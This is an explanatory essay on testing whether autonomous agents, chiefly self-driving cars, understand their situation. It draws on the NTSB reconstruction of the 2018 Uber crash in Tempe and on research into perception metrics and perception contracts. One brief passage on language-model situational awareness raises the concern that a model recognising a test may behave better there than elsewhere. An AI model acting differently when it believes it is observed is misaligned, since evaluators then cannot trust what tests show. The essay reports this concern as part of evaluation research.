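# Testing whether an autonomous agent understands its situation well enough to act safely

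## What it means for a machine to know its situation

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some stretch of time without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, crewless ships and software agents built on language models, which read files, run commands and send messages. Every such agent acts on an internal account of its surroundings, its own state, what these mean for its task and what will probably happen next. If that account is wrong, the agent can do harm even when every part of it works as its makers intended. The usual term for having an accurate account is *situation awareness*, which comes from research on pilots and other human operators. Engineers, accident investigators and, more recently, people who evaluate language models have to find out whether a machine has it.

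### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how such an error develops. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo sport utility vehicle was driving a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash largely from the driving system's logs, so anyone can look up what the system's internal model contained in the last seconds before the impact.

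According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing the label it gave her, mostly based on data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
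|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | left lane and static by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path |

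The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the labels mattered because the software used them to predict objects' paths. Each class of object had a typical goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to generate likely paths. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software dropped its earlier tracking history and calculated its path afresh.

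A person walking across the road from left to right therefore appeared in the model as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the next lane. The key fact was her sideways movement, which could be detected only by comparing several readings, and the software kept discarding them. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have projected a crossing path from her measured speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did.

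At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object on the right. At 1.2 seconds it identified the object as a bicycle fully in the car's lane. The swerve was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency but did not brake. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any case that required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When one occurred, the system held back braking for one second. The engineers wanted this pause because they feared false alarms and needless violent manoeuvres. It also gave the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the pause began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the system would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision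 less severe. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. That finding concerns the human backup and doesn't change the machine's error. For more than four seconds, the machine had detected an object but wrongly predicted where it was going.

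Uber later replayed the crash data through a newer version of its software, which kept the tracking history when a label changed. The company told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This evidence is limited because Uber ran the simulation itself, on the case its engineers by then knew best. The new version also contained other changes, so the result cannot show how much keeping the history contributed.

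### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), first formally defined situation awareness in 1988. Her model, still the most widely cited, has three levels. Perception means registering the things in the environment and their current state. Comprehension means working out what they mean for one's goals. Projection means anticipating what they will do next. Each level depends on the one before it, so a small error in perception can become a large error in projection.

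In Tempe, the system partly succeeded at the lowest level, locating the woman roughly correctly from the start but misidentifying her throughout. Comprehension failed because the system judged that she had no bearing on the car's route, and projection failed because it predicted her path incorrectly until she was already in the lane. A test that scored only detection, by measuring whether the system noticed an object and at what range, would have given it good marks on the night of the crash.

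The levels apply fairly well to machines, and in one respect they are easier to work with. Critics have long called the concept circular, because people infer from a pilot's mistake that he lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the mistake. Researchers try to avoid this by, for instance, freezing a simulation and questioning the operator. With Uber's car, the NTSB could read the false prediction in the log, so its evidence of the error did not depend on the collision that followed.

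This works when the designers have built the levels as separate components. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) proposes such an architecture. A perception module turns raw sensor data into a description of the world. A situation-awareness function works out what the description implies for the agent's goals and builds a map of possible futures. A decision-making function then picks a plan and carries out its first step. (Endsley includes perception in "situation awareness" and Sifakis does not, but the difference is only in naming.) Other agents lack these separate components. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering angles doesn't have to represent a predicted path explicitly, and neither does a language model. It still makes sense to ask whether such agents perceive, comprehend and project, but a tester can't find out by inspecting a separate component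 for each.

### What has to be accurate

An agent's *situational model* is its whole internal account of its situation. A *belief* is a single entry in that model, such as "a bicycle is travelling in the left lane". The term implies nothing here about consciousness. *Ground truth* is the best independent record of the actual situation, and testers compare the agent's beliefs against it. An agent has situation awareness when its situational model is accurate in the respects that matter for the task.

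It is hard to specify which facts an agent needs to know, but Dahn, Fuchs and Gross, in *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents*, offer a definition precise enough to program. A fact is relevant to a given goal if including it in the agent's decision process changes the action selected, the action's quality, or the agent's confidence in it. A situation is the set of relevant facts, and the agent is situation-aware if it can build a representation containing all of them before the situation changes. The time limit is useful because an agent can recognize a relevant fact too late, as Uber's system did when it determined, only 1.2 seconds before impact, that something was in its lane.

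The definition is weak if relevance is judged by the agent's existing decision process. Uber's software stopped using the woman's earlier positions once it changed her label, so by that reading the positions were irrelevant and the software overlooked nothing. For safety, relevance has to be judged by a standard outside the agent. A *safety-relevant error* is an error in the situational model that can change the agent's action from safe to unsafe. By this standard, the same mistake can matter at one moment and not at another. Labelling the woman a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact led the software to predict that she would travel up the left lane, but the same label at 1.2 seconds did not make matters worse, because by then the software had the obstacle in the right place.

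Dahn and colleagues also hold that situation awareness is all or nothing. They argue that calling an agent "90% situation-aware" makes no sense because a single missing fact can cause complete failure. They are right about any one moment, and their point is a good reason to distrust averages over many beliefs. But a tester can still count how often, over thousands of moments, the agent had every fact it needed.

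They add that an agent can never know that it is situation-aware, because there may always be a relevant fact it doesn't know about. It can sometimes know that it is not situation-aware, for example when a prediction fails. So the assessment has to be made from outside the agent or in hindsight. In Tempe, even failed predictions were of little use to the system. When an object that it had predicted would stay still moved, the software treated the next sighting as a different object and had nothing to compare it with.

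### The conditions of use

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which an agent is meant to operate. Uber's covered certain mapped routes at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in most weather but not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all these limits. An operational design domain can specify places and conditions, but not everything the agent may encounter there. An *open environment* is one where nobody can fully list or model the possible situations in advance. A city street is an open environment even when engineers have mapped every kerb.

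Uber, however, had foreseen that its cars might meet people crossing between intersections, like the woman in Tempe, but it made no provision for them in the software. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. It helps to separate omissions like this from situations no one had thought of, because a list can fix only the omissions.

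*Testing* means running the agent in chosen situations and comparing what happens with what should happen. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its written specification, by proof where possible. *Validation* means checking whether a system that meets its specification works well in actual use. The one-second pause in braking shows how the last two differ. The system paused, then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as its designers had specified, so it would have passed verification even though the specification was at fault. Sifakis repeats the old caution that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence, yet engineers have so far had to rely on it for neural networks, whose inner structure is hard to analyze.

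### Three ways to go wrong

An agent's picture of its situation can lead to harm in three different ways, and each calls for its own kind of test.

An agent's belief about its situation may be false. The system predicted that the woman would stay put or travel up the left lane, but she did neither. To find such errors, a tester needs the agent's beliefs, a ground truth and a rule for comparing them.

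An agent can also hold a true belief and still act unsafely. Uber's system correctly registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld the brakes. Tests of the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car show how much this mattered. Uber had switched that braking off, partly because the two companies' radars worked on the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement for the NTSB. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy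 or slowed markedly before hitting it. An agent that recognises danger late can therefore still save a life if it acts properly on that belief. The test for this failure is to give the decision component correct beliefs and check what it does with them.

The last possibility is that the agent has the right belief but doesn't use it when choosing an action. Dahn and colleagues treat these as separate steps, in which one part of the agent has to supply the relevant facts and the part that makes decisions has to be able to take them into account. The discarded tracking history comes close to this fault, since the earlier positions were accurate but were left out of the calculation. A clearer example would be a software agent that notes in its working text that a database is live, then runs the same deletion command it would have run on a practice copy. Comparing beliefs with facts will not expose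 this fault, because the belief is correct. The tester has to change only the belief and see whether the action changes.

All three can look the same from the outside, because in each case the car fails to stop. Sifakis gives the example of an agent that drives through a red light. Its behaviour alone does not show whether it was ignorant of the rule or knew the rule and gave something else priority. He concludes that telling these apart requires access to the agent's knowledge and reasoning, which he thinks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to get with present AI systems. That seems too pessimistic for a system like Uber's, whose logs gave investigators enough information to distinguish a false prediction from a bad braking rule, but it is a fair warning about agents that keep no such logs.

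### The other sense of the term

In writing on language models, "situational awareness" often has the narrower meaning of a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in, including whether someone is testing it. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure this. It tested, among other things, whether a model could recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell a test from a conversation with a real user.

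An engineer wants a car to know as much as possible about the road, while an evaluator may worry about a language model that recognises a test, since it may behave better there than elsewhere. But both are asking whether the agent's beliefs about its own circumstances are true, and for a software agent a single belief can matter to both. Suppose an agent in a security exercise comes upon a server and believes that it is part of the exercise. That belief is about the agent's surroundings and also about whether the consequences are real. If the belief is false, the agent may attack a stranger's machine.

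These distinctions determine the order of the work. The accuracy requirement comes first, because without it nobody can judge whether a belief is accurate enough. Testers can then measure the agent's beliefs against the facts and verify that its decisions are safe when its beliefs meet the requirement. Those results hold only for the situations tested, so choosing the situations is a separate problem, and testers then have to estimate how much their choice missed. Once the agent is in use, a monitor has to catch the situations they missed as they occur. Finally, someone has to decide from all of this evidence whether to let the agent operate.

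## Working out how accurate the agent's model must be

No agent's model of its situation is perfectly accurate, so testers need to know how much error is tolerable before they measure it. That depends on how the agent uses the model, because the same error can be dangerous at one moment and harmless at another, as the label "bicycle" was in the Tempe crash. Engineers therefore start with the action, work out what must be true for it to be safe, and use those conditions to set requirements for the model's accuracy.

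### Stopping for a pedestrian

Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. Half a second passes between the sensors registering her and the brakes taking hold, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². With v for the speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the room it needs is:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

The car covers 7.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking, or 26.25 m in all, so its situational model must contain the pedestrian by the time she is 26.25 m away.

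Suppose instead that the model contains her but places her 2 m too far away, and the car brakes at the last moment the model allows. The car will still need 2 m to stop when it reaches her, and will hit her at √(2 × 6 × 2), or about 4.9 m/s (11 mph). If the model placed her 2 m too close, the car would only stop 2 m early. The requirement should therefore be stricter about overestimates of distance than about underestimates. A plain average of the errors would hide the problem because the two kinds cancel out. A designer can also add a margin. If the car brakes at a measured distance of 28.25 m, a 2 m overestimate no longer causes a collision, but a 2 m underestimate makes the car start braking 4 m sooner than it needs to.

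On a wet road the same car might manage only 3 m/s², and it then needs 45 m to stop. A sensor that first detects pedestrians at 40 m is therefore adequate only on a dry road. A car that mistakes a wet road for a dry one and brakes at 26.25 m will hit the pedestrian at 10.6 m/s, more than twice the impact speed that the range error produced, so the belief about the road surface matters more than the belief about range. If the model has the road surface right, the car can use the same sensor safely by slowing to 14 m/s, at which it stops in just under 40 m. A designer who cannot improve the perception can sometimes relax the requirement by changing how the agent behaves.

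In most driving situations, the required accuracy can't be worked out with one line of algebra. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues) proposes finding it by simulation. The tester takes a scenario that the car handles safely when its beliefs are exact, adds errors to those beliefs at every time step, and records which sequences of errors bring the car too close to something. The boundary between safe and unsafe sequences becomes the requirement. It might limit the car's error about its own position, along and across the road, and set how far in front, behind and to each side the car must identify every object.

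The search space is enormous because a scene contains many objects with many attributes, and the errors can differ at every step. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving out physically impossible errors and obstacles that could not collide with the car. They also suggest replacing photorealistic simulation with a simple model of motion, which could run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

### Ten chances to see her

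A perception system usually gets more than one chance to detect an object. Suppose the car on the dry road processes a camera frame every 0.1 seconds and can detect the pedestrian from 40 m. It moves 1.5 m between frames, so it gets ten chances to detect her before it is too late to stop, at 40 m, 38.5 m, and so on down to 26.5 m.

Suppose also that the detector misses her in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that a detector that fails in one frame fails in all of them, the probability is one in ten. A detector with fully correlated misses is therefore a billion times more likely to miss her altogether than one with independent misses, even though both have the same accuracy per frame.

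Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and a small share of persistent failures is enough to determine how often they miss a pedestrian completely. If the light or the pedestrian's clothing makes her undetectable throughout 1 encounter in 100, and the detector misses 9% of frames independently in the other 99, its miss rate per frame is still about 10%. But the probability of missing her in every frame is now about 1%, and practically all of it comes from the encounters in which she is undetectable.

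Published evidence suggests that long runs of misses are common. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran a standard lidar detector on recorded driving data and estimated that the average run of misses lasted from a few frames to about 50. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10% per frame, the average run would last 1.1 frames. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a detector using both camera and lidar that missed a vehicle almost directly in the test car's path for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 consecutive frames at ten frames per second.

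Testers therefore need to record how often misses occur, how long they last and at what distances. This requires ground truth that tracks each object over time, and many encounters to establish that persistent misses are very rare. The requirement should also state how many chances the agent has to detect an object. The car that slowed to 14 m/s on the wet road can stop in time only if it detects the pedestrian in the first frame. To have ten chances, it would have to slow to about 11.8 m/s.

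### Scoring errors by their consequences

Researchers usually rank object detectors by *mean average precision*, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. The score doesn't account for where the objects are. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course.

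*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely different scores track the collision rate in simulated driving, using figures from the group's own earlier study. Mean average precision had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, and the group's safety-oriented score had a correlation of 0.925. Squaring these correlations shows that mean average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates, and the safety-oriented score for about 86%. Average accuracy is therefore of some use for ranking detectors, but neither it nor a score that correlates better can show whether any detector is good enough.

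Their score compares the box that a detector draws around an object with the true box, as seen from the car. In the camera view, the drawn box should cover the whole true box. Seen from above, its nearest point and visible corners should be no farther from the car than those of the true box. This second test does not penalize a box drawn too close to the car, as in the pedestrian example, where only overestimating the distance was dangerous. Liao and colleagues also retrained an existing driving model to give more weight to errors on the near side of objects, and report that its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

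Kaul and colleagues instead score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required while undetected. For a stationary object, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for deceleration. With the half-second delay used above, stopping for a pedestrian requires 3.5 m/s² if the car first registers her at 40 m, and 9 m/s², close to the limit of most cars, if it first registers her at 20 m. They similarly score a phantom object by the speed the car would needlessly lose. In tests on two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Even a long miss is not always dangerous. The vehicle that went unregistered for 16 seconds never required more than moderate braking of 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

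A *planner-centred metric* measures how much perception errors change the path that the car's planner chooses. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run produces a probability distribution over the car's future positions, and the score is the divergence between the two distributions. A perfect detector scores zero, and errors about objects that don't affect the route add almost nothing to the score.

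To test the metric, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of faulty detections that their metric and a conventional score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' answers matched the new metric's ranking 79% of the time. This is modest support, because the researchers generated the errors artificially, some workers seem to have misunderstood the task, and the test measured opinions about danger rather than collisions.

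The size of a change in plan does not always match the harm it does. A car can make a wide detour around a phantom traffic cone with little harm, while a slight shift can make it hit a real one. For this reason, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) measures a perception error by its effect on the planner's preferences. Many planners give each possible action a *utility*, a number for how good its outcome would be, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The metric is how much the error reduces the planner's preference for the action that would have been best given the truth.

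In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car 2 m wide is driving along the middle of a road 6 m wide, with a cone somewhere ahead. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has −5, and driving past has 0. The cone is really between 2 and 3 m to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better than braking by 5. If the perception system makes a 2 m error and places the cone between 0 and 1 m to the left, in the car's path, driving on appears worse than braking by 5. The preference for driving on has dropped by 10, and the car brakes unnecessarily. A 1 m error, which places the cone between 1 and 2 m to the left, does not change the preference. Li and Yang call the part of an error that shifts the preference planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

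When they applied the metric to successive versions of a detector during training, the conventional score tended to keep rising, while the planner-centred scores barely improved after the 7th of 15 passes through the data. They also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of real perception errors on which the metrics disagreed. The drivers agreed with the utility-based metric over the conventional score in 82% of cases, and over Philion and colleagues' metric in 61%.

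The same reasoning applies to beliefs about things other than distance. Suppose a software agent is about to delete what it believes is a practice copy of a database. If deleting a copy gains one unit of utility and deleting the live database loses 10,000, deletion makes sense only if the probability that the database is live is below about 1 in 10,000. Few tests could establish a probability that low. The designer can ease the requirement by making a backup first, which reduces the loss, just as slowing down eased it for the car.

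A planner-centred score is unreliable if the planner is flawed. Uber's planner paused before braking, so a metric built on it would have treated a failure to see the woman in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash as almost harmless.

### From error rates to accident rates

These scores compare errors with one another, but deciding whether to put a car on the road requires a probability of harm. One way to calculate it starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a detector reports each class of object for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to work out the behaviour of the whole system from such a table.

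In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells, with a sidewalk beside cell 57. It must stop at cell 56 if and only if there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Out of every 15 times a pedestrian is present, the detector reports "pedestrian" 10 times, "object" 2 times and "empty" 3 times. At every step the car acts on the latest report, braking to a stop for a pedestrian, slowing to a crawl for an object and speeding up if the sidewalk seems empty. Since each report leads to a known speed and position, the table gives the probability of every move. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Standard software can then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that meet the requirement.

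Detection errors can build up quickly. A car that starts at 10 cells per step can lose only one unit of speed at a time, so it must slow down at every step to stop at cell 56. Reports of "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, so it slows down at each of the first nine steps with probability 12/15. The last step needs a report of "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15. The car therefore stops for the pedestrian with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09, even though the detector is right two times in three. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

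This calculation treats each report as independent of the one before. That assumption was optimistic for the car with ten chances to see a pedestrian, because one detection was enough, but it is pessimistic here, because the car needs ten suitable reports in a row. If the detector repeated its first report at every step, the car would stop 10 times in 15. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The method also leaves the designer to decide what the detector should prioritize. Badithela and colleagues found that tuning the detector to catch more pedestrians made the car stop more often when nobody was there.

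Popov and colleagues model accidents over thousands of hours of driving. They took the hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, counting a situation as hazardous if two vehicles could collide within 5 seconds under set assumptions about braking and acceleration. Hazards came about 18 seconds apart and lasted about 4 seconds. In the model, the car either recognises a hazard at once or overlooks it for a time, and each case has its own probability of ending in an accident. The probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2% if the car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and 8% if it overlooks 5 in 10,000.

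A rough calculation shows where the 2% comes from. In 9,100 hours the car meets about 1.5 million hazards and overlooks about 150 of them. The researchers assumed that 1 or 2 in 10,000 of the hazards that the car recognises late end in an accident, which gives a 1.5% to 3% chance of an accident over that time. They had no data for this assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were 1 in 100, an accident would be more likely than not. The model is therefore better for finding out which quantities matter than for predicting an accident rate, and the researchers also see much of its value in the first use.

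However, varying how long a hazard went unnoticed made no visible difference only because the model assigns the same probability of an accident however long the oversight lasts. For the car approaching the pedestrian, the length of the oversight decides whether there is an accident. The finding about hazards that the car recognises immediately is more dependable. If just one in a million of these still ends in an accident, the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours rises above 80%, because the car meets so many of them. The car's response to a correct belief may therefore have to meet a stricter requirement than the belief itself.

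### Perception contracts

Both calculations need error rates, which are hard to measure when errors are rare and correlated. A *perception contract* avoids this by stating a bound on the error and proving that the controller, the component that steers and brakes, is safe whenever the perception stays within it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out the definition. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and let M(x) be the set of readings that the contract allows when the true state is x. The contract has to meet two conditions:

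- *Conformance*: in every state in R, and in every environment that the contract covers, the actual reading falls within M(x).
- *Correctness*: from every state in R, the controller's action keeps the system in R, whichever reading in M(x) it receives.

For the pedestrian on the dry road, the contract might be that every frame taken within 40 m of her gives her position to within 2 m. A controller that brakes as soon as a reading falls to 29.75 m or less will then always stop in time. The car needs 26.25 m to stop and moves 1.5 m between frames, so at least one frame occurs while she is between 26.25 and 27.75 m away. The reading in that frame is at most 29.75 m, so the car starts braking by then, while it still has room to stop.

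The proof covers only correctness. Conformance concerns how a camera and a neural network behave in every light and weather condition that the contract covers, and researchers can check it only by sampling. The detector that misses 10% of frames breaks this contract. Its designer would have to write a looser contract that allows for misses, and then find a more cautious controller that is safe under it.

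For complicated systems, a computer has to search for the proof. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a way to check a controller against the worst possible sequence of perception errors over a set period. When a proof fails, the reason can be informative. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure that adjusts a contract using test data and the safety requirement, and applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The procedure identifies the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely, and can also find conditions that may cause the system to fail, such as a sun low on the horizon. Designers can write such conditions into the operational design domain.

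A contract can also help during operation, when nobody knows the true state. Miao and colleagues use it in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a reading, and the controller then acts on the riskiest of them. If the contract allows an error of 2 m, a reading of 30 m means the pedestrian may be anywhere from 28 to 32 m away, so the car acts as if she were 28 m away.

The same step extends ordinary safety rules to imprecise beliefs. One well-known set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines minimum safe distances between vehicles, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it to decide which undetected objects should count against a detector. Such rules assume exact distances and speeds, so an agent that has only a range of possible values must satisfy the rule at every point in the range. Suppose the car measures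 its distance to the pedestrian as 30 m and its own speed as 15 m/s. It needs 26.25 m to stop, so it seems to have almost 4 m to spare. But if the true values could be 28 m and 16 m/s, it needs 29.3 m and should already be braking.

Acting on the worst case could make an agent too cautious to be useful. Miao and colleagues tested for this on simulated cruise control, in which a car uses neural networks to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. They took 45 scenarios, in varied weather and on varied roads, in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them (73%), and its journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to the neural network that had learned from data which states could lie behind each reading. In those scenarios, the true state fell outside the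 set the network gave. The proof fails whenever the bound is wrong, which is most likely in conditions that the data did not cover. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses this weakness with a method that adapts to inputs unlike the training data, whereas earlier guarantees relied on a fixed error bound.

### When the planner changes

The main objection to all of these methods is that a requirement derived for one planner may not hold for another. Li and Yang compare two cars travelling at 14 m/s. One puts comfort first and brakes at no more than 4 m/s², so it needs about 30 m to stop. The other brakes at up to 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m. For the gentler car, the worst place to miss a stationary obstacle is 30 m ahead, because it could not have avoided a nearer one even if it had seen it. This assumes that every collision counts the same, since seeing a nearer obstacle could still have let the car hit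 it more slowly. A detector that reliably finds obstacles by the time they are 20 m away meets the harder-braking car's requirement but would be dangerous in the gentler one. Manufacturers update their software often, so a requirement may not stay valid for long.

Li and Yang accept that their scores depend on the planner and say that nobody should compare scores from different planners. They do not think this is necessarily a drawback, because the harm an error does depends on how the car responds to it. In practice, the calculation can be repeated after every change, which need not take long. Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, built a probabilistic model of a drone that searches for objects and collects them, with over 116 million states. Building it took about 8 minutes and checking a property took 5 to 14 minutes, whereas 10,000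 ordinary simulation runs would have taken more than two weeks. They note that one decision procedure can easily replace another in the model. This speed depends on a coarse model, whose link to the real drone they had not yet proved.

Other methods do not use the planner. The braking score of Kaul and colleagues and the box comparison of Liao and colleagues need only the positions and movements of the objects and the car, so they are stable across software updates. But they still contain assumptions about how the car will respond. For example, Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and a slower planner would need harder braking than their score indicates. They propose the score for finding errors worth investigating and say that it does not replace tests in which the car drives.

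Perception contracts offer a stronger reply, because only their correctness condition depends on the controller. If a manufacturer replaces the controller, its engineers have to prove that the new one is safe under the same error bound, but they can keep the evidence that the perception stays within that bound. But that evidence covers only the states in R and the environments they sampled. A controller that drives faster or follows other vehicles more closely will put the car in situations that the old one avoided, and the engineers will have to measure the perception errors there too.

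## Comparing the agent's model with the facts

An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its beliefs, so a tester who only watches what it does may miss its errors. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a delivery vehicle on a factory floor that meets two posts slightly farther apart than its own width. If it drives between them, it may have measured the gap correctly, or it may have misclassified one of the posts and got through by luck. In the second case, it could hit the posts next time, if the gap is narrower. They therefore want test rigs to be "state-aware", meaning that they record the real state of the surroundings, the vehicle's internal state and what the vehicle "thinks" it saw.

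A driving model can score well on planning without seeing the road. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving and withheld different inputs from each. One version received no camera images, only text giving the car's motion, recent positions and route. Its planning scores matched or exceeded those of a version that also had images and wrote out its reasoning. A likely explanation is that the recent positions already reflect what the human driver saw. If the driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, a model that continued the braking would score well without any information about the pedestrian.

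Researchers who study people face the same problem. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reject performance as a stand-in for awareness because other factors affect how awareness translates into performance. The tester therefore needs to find out what the agent believes.

### Recording what the agent believed

Comparing the agent's model with the facts is easiest when the agent keeps an explicit model in a separate component, as in the design that Sifakis and Harel (2023) describe in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. The agent updates this model on every cycle, perhaps ten times a second. A tester can timestamp and log the whole model, including the map and the predicted paths.

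The log should record what reaches the planner. A tracking stage usually sits between the detector and the planner and discards detections that look like false alarms, so a log of the detector's output may include a pedestrian who is missing from the planner's input. If the planner's input is wrong, a second log from the detector helps to locate the fault.

Some agents have no such model to log. The tester can then question the agent, if it handles language, or train a separate program to extract facts from its internal activity. Both methods are less direct than logging and need their own checks.

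### How true is the ground truth?

In a simulator, ground truth is exact because the program that draws the scene has a record of every object's position. That record includes objects that no sensor could have detected, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Counting her as a miss would penalise the detector for something it could not do, but leaving her out of the comparison would hide a real danger. A fairer test is whether the agent's model marks the space behind the lorry as unseen.

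On a test track, engineers can survey the fixed objects and fit the moving ones with precise satellite receivers. On public roads, they have to rely on better sensors than the agent's own or on people who label the recordings afterwards. These references have errors too. Suppose the agent's distances differ from the reference's with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the reference itself has an error of 0.3 m, measured against surveyed targets. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the agent's own error is √(0.5² − 0.3²), or 0.4 m. Timing can cause a larger error. At 15 m/s, a clock difference of 0.1 seconds between the car and the reference shifts every stationary object by 1.5 m, which is most of the 2 m that the perception contract for the pedestrian allowed.

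Human labels also contain mistakes. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ran automatic consistency checks on the labels of a public driving dataset as if they were a perception system's output, and found mismatches.

Errors in the labels matter most when the agent itself makes few errors. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and for every 1,000 real pedestrians the labels contain 3 who were not there. The comparison will show about 4 misses, of which 3 are errors in the labels. With so few disagreements, a person can check each one and decide whether the detector or the label was wrong. But this check won't reveal errors that the detector and the labels share. If a pedestrian in dark clothes is invisible in the camera image, the detector will miss her and so will someone labelling the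 same image. Where possible, the labels should therefore be based on data from a different kind of sensor.

### Matching and scoring

Before scoring a belief, the tester has to decide which fact it is about. Suppose two pedestrians are 30 m and 33 m ahead, and the agent's model contains pedestrians at 32 m and 35 m. A program that pairs the closest items first will match the belief at 32 m with the person at 33 m. That leaves a belief at 35 m and a person at 30 m, which are too far apart to be a plausible pair, so the program reports one small error, one missed pedestrian and one phantom pedestrian. A program that minimises the total distance will pair 32 with 30 and 35 with 33, and report that the agent places both people 2 m too far away. That consistent overestimate is dangerous for a car that brakes at the last moment. Following both people over several seconds usually shows which matching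 is right.

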